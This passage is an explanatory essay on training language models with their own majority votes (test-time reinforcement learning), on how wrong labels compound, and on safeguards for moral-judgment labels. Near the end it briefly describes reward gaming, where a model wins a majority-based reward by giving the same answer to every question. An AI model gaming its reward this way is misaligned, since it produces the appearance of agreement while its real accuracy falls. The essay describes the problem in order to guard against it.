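Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training small models on records of online chess games. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached ratings of around 1500 when they played at a temperature near zero. Much of the gain came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that weak players make different blunders at critical moments. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass those players. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in the games it learned from.

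In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with simulated experts who wrote about invented facts. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts was right more than 80% of the time at temperature 0, but about 20% of the time at temperature 1. Experts this weak were useful only because their errors were spread over many wrong answers, which can't happen on a moral question with two options.

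Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote among them is unreliable. They describe two other ways a model can surpass the experts. In the first, people write more about subjects they understand, so the training data contain more good answers than a poll of everyone would. In the second, the model combines facts that no single expert knew all of. Both could help with the factual side of a moral question, such as what hospital rules usually allow. It is much less clear that people with good moral judgment write more about moral questions than people with strong opinions do.

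### A model that learns from its own votes

Most experiments with majority labels use one model as both voter and student. The standard method is test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Sample many responses to each question, often 32 or 64.
2. Treat the most frequent final answer as correct.
3. Give each response a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
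4. Adjust the model to make rewarded responses more likely.
5. Repeat with the adjusted model.

Training on a majority verdict changes the model, so each vote affects the next. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that when the most frequent answer is wrong, responses that give it earn the reward and correct ones earn nothing, so the wrong answer gets an even larger share of the next vote. Once the model has almost stopped producing the correct answer, it is unlikely to recover.

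A simple calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a model judges many similar cases, with nine samples per case. After each round of training, it gives the correct verdict as often as the labels did:

| Training rounds | Correct verdicts, starting at 60% | Correct verdicts, starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 0.01% |

The votes become equally lopsided in both columns, so a developer without an answer key couldn't tell which model was improving.

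*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a small Qwen model trained on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. Nearly all of the model's majority answers were wrong from the start. During training, the average share of samples that gave the most common answer rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. All four training methods the researchers tried on this model and test collapsed, including their own, which gives narrow majorities less influence.

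The model's accuracy could not fall much, since it began at 0.8%. More worryingly, TTRL reduced the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9% on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. But TTRL also raised its accuracy from 50.7% to 62.3% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and a larger Qwen model improved on all six tests in the study. So training on majority labels can help or harm the same model, even with the same method.

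### Why wrong labels can still train a model well

In mathematics, training on majority verdicts sometimes corrects a wrong majority, so it does more than copy the verdicts. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained a small Qwen model on majority labels and tested it on 134 hard problems that it hadn't trained on. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change.

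The researchers think this happens because the problems all share one set of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Each label contributes a change to those numbers, and the training software adds up the changes from a batch of problems, 256 in this case. At typical batch sizes, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that problem. The researchers looked at 76 problems in the first batch whose majority answer was wrong and estimated that the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the model was learning better methods from the labels on other problems.

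Training is therefore a kind of vote among labels, and it has the same weakness as a vote among models. If *B* wrong labels each add an error of typical size *s*, the squared size of their combined error is

$$B s^2\,\bigl(1+(B-1)\,\rho_e\bigr)$$

where $\rho_e$ measures how closely the errors point in the same direction. The factor in brackets has the same form as the one that reduces the effective number of votes on a correlated panel. When errors are unrelated, $\rho_e$ is zero and their combined size grows only with the square root of *B*. The pushes from correct answers share a direction, so in a large batch they grow almost in proportion to *B* and overwhelm the errors. When errors share a direction as well, they grow just as fast, and a larger batch doesn't help.

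Wilson and colleagues demonstrated this by starting from correct rewards and flipping some of them. In one test they chose the flips at random. In another they used a rule, which penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows how closely the resulting update pointed in the correct direction, where 1 is the same direction, 0 is unrelated and a negative number is partly opposite:

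| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by a rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Values slightly above 1 are estimation errors.) Random mistakes in 30% of the rewards did not visibly harm the direction of training, but mistakes produced by a rule in 20% of them nearly destroyed it. In all five models the researchers measured, the mistakes in majority labels behaved like the random ones.

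This explains why TTRL can work and suggests why Wang and colleagues' model collapsed. The outcome depends on whether errors push the model in the same direction, either across questions or across repeated rounds on the same questions. Wilson and colleagues used fresh problems at every step. Wang and colleagues' model went through the same 30 problems 240 times, so the effects of the same wrong labels could accumulate. It also found so few correct answers that there was little to offset the errors. Repetition alone isn't enough to cause a collapse, since the same model improved after 80 passes through another set of 83 problems.

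Training on correct labels still produced a better model. On MATH-500, majority labels raised the accuracy of Wilson and colleagues' model by 23.7 percentage points for a single answer, but by only 2.6 points for the majority answer from 64 attempts. Correct labels raised accuracy by 26.2 and 9.9 points. Majority labels therefore achieved most of what the developer in the opening example hoped for, a single answer as good as a vote, but improved the vote itself much less. These were short runs on one model, and the small errors left at each step accumulated slightly faster than purely random errors would have.

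### Would moral labels behave like mathematics labels?

Wrong moral labels are more likely than wrong mathematical labels to err in the same direction. In mathematics, one wrong label might be 17 and the next 204, and a model can't learn much from them beyond those two wrong answers. On two-option moral questions, every wrong label is one of the same two verdicts. Many of the biases described in earlier sections also work like the rule in Wilson and colleagues' test. For example, a preference for inaction produces the same kind of mistake in questions about a deer, a colleague's wrongdoing and a phone call, and training on those labels could strengthen the preference across moral questions.

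Wilson and colleagues themselves expect majority labels to fail where people widely share a misconception. Some moral errors should still cancel out, such as misreading a detail in one case. Balanced wording would also help with models that favour the word "no", because their wrong labels would then fall in both directions, but it wouldn't remove a preference for inaction.

The easiest way for a model to earn a reward based on majority verdicts is to give the same answer to everything. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could satisfy a majority vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Anyone who read the answers would notice this, just as they would notice a model that answered "unacceptable" to every moral case. But a model that answered "unacceptable" to every case about a particular group might look as if it held a firm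 principle.

No published study appears to have trained a model on majority verdicts about moral questions and then tested it against an independent standard. The collective moral score study adjusted a Llama model towards a panel's consensus, but tested it only against that consensus. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that training on majority votes strengthens whichever response to harmful requests already dominates, although most of the changes they measured were towards refusal.

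The closest moral test comes from Google DeepMind and uses a model's own judgments instead of votes. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took 156 dilemmas from classic books and had a small Gemma model write eight arguments about each from an assigned ethical outlook, such as utilitarianism. The same model compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training rewarded the arguments that won. The researchers then gave the model moral tests that it hadn't trained on:

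| What the model does | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts a user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training made the model more decisive and less sensitive to order, but no better at the tasks that tested its judgment. Its score for finding the intended moral of a fable fell by three points, but this is only weak evidence of worse moral judgment because the task is partly reading comprehension. The result is better evidence that a developer can't infer improvement from consistency. The model also became less dependable at comparing arguments written by people. The share of pairs with no clear winner rose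 from 33.5% to 47.3%, even though the model's own verdicts had become steadier.

### Leaving narrow majorities unlabelled

One safeguard is to give no label when the vote is close. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) reward an answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise answers that are both rare and uncertain. With 32 samples per problem, a small Qwen model trained this way reached 8.4% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 2.6% when trained on ordinary majority labels. Averaged over five tests, the advantage was only 1.6 points.

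These thresholds suit questions with many possible answers. On a two-option question, the leading answer always has at least half the votes, so only the second condition matters. With nine votes, that condition would exclude five-to-four majorities but accept the six-to-three verdict on the nurse.

A developer could demand wider majorities, but whether this helps depends on how consistent the model's errors are. Take model A again, along with a model C that is identical except that it is right only 5% of the time, instead of 30%, on the harder questions:

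| Votes needed for a label | Model A: cases labelled | Model A: labels correct | Model C: cases labelled | Model C: labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 100% | 72% | 100% | 69% |
| 7 of 9 | 66% | 79% | 81% | 63% |
| 9 of 9 | 11% | 89% | 28% | 33% |

A stricter rule improves model A's labels because its wrong verdicts tend to have narrower majorities than its correct ones. The same rule makes model C's labels much worse, because model C is so consistently wrong on the harder questions that its verdicts on them meet the rule more often than its verdicts on the easier ones. Two thirds of its unanimous labels are wrong. Since a moral bias can be very consistent, a developer shouldn't assume that labels with wide majorities are safe.

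### Keeping the vote shares

A developer can record the split, rather than discard the minority, by using a soft label, which gives each answer a weight. For the nurse, the label would be 67% "unacceptable" and 33% "acceptable". A model that learned these shares exactly would answer "unacceptable" 67% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0. The developer could therefore get the majority verdict from one answer at temperature 0, and estimate the split by sampling many answers at temperature 1.

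These soft labels also slow the feedback loop. If a model gives the correct verdict 40% of the time and then learns to reproduce its own vote shares, it should still give that verdict about 40% of the time after the next round. The majority verdict is still wrong, but the correct one doesn't disappear, so a later correction can reinforce it.

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, tested a related method on mathematics and science questions. Because the correct answer is sometimes in the minority, their method treats every sampled answer as a possible label, with more weight on the more frequent ones. A small Qwen model's average accuracy rose from 38.0% to 42.2% with majority labels, 51.0% with their method and 51.4% with correct labels. The method also penalises all responses to a question when agreement is very low and gives uncertain questions less influence, so the improvement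 can't be attributed entirely to how it weights the answers. On a second model, the method closed a bit more than half of the gap between majority labels and correct ones.

If a model calls an act wrong in 67% of its samples, the resulting soft label of 0.67 isn't the probability that the act is wrong.

### Checks from outside the vote

In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. Liao and colleagues add independent evidence by having a second model turn each mathematical solution into a short program and run it. Answers the program confirms get extra votes. For one small Qwen model, this raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.8% with ordinary TTRL to 20.8%. Each of the five models tested gained between 1.5 and 2.9 points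 on average over three tests.

No program can confirm that the nurse acted wrongly, but a program can check some parts of a moral judgment. A developer could reject responses that contradict the facts of the case, for example by claiming that the friend had objected. The developer could also withhold a label when a model's verdict changes after a harmless change of wording. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a logic program to check whether the two duties in each candidate dilemma conflicted, and 156 of 185 passed. That check can show that a dilemma has no easy solution, but not which duty should take priority.

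Developers can also vary the standard used to label the data. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early method from 2022 for training a model on feedback from another model, used several written principles to compare responses, so the training signal averaged over them. This makes the result depend less on the wording of any one principle, but it doesn't help if the model applying the principles has the same bias under all of them.

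The remaining check for a developer who trains on moral verdicts is to test each new version on human-judged cases kept out of training, and to stop if agreement keeps rising while accuracy doesn't. Wang and colleagues could recognise their model's collapse only because they had the answers to the AIME problems. The original votes are also worth saving, since they take up almost no space and the trained model can no longer reproduce them.
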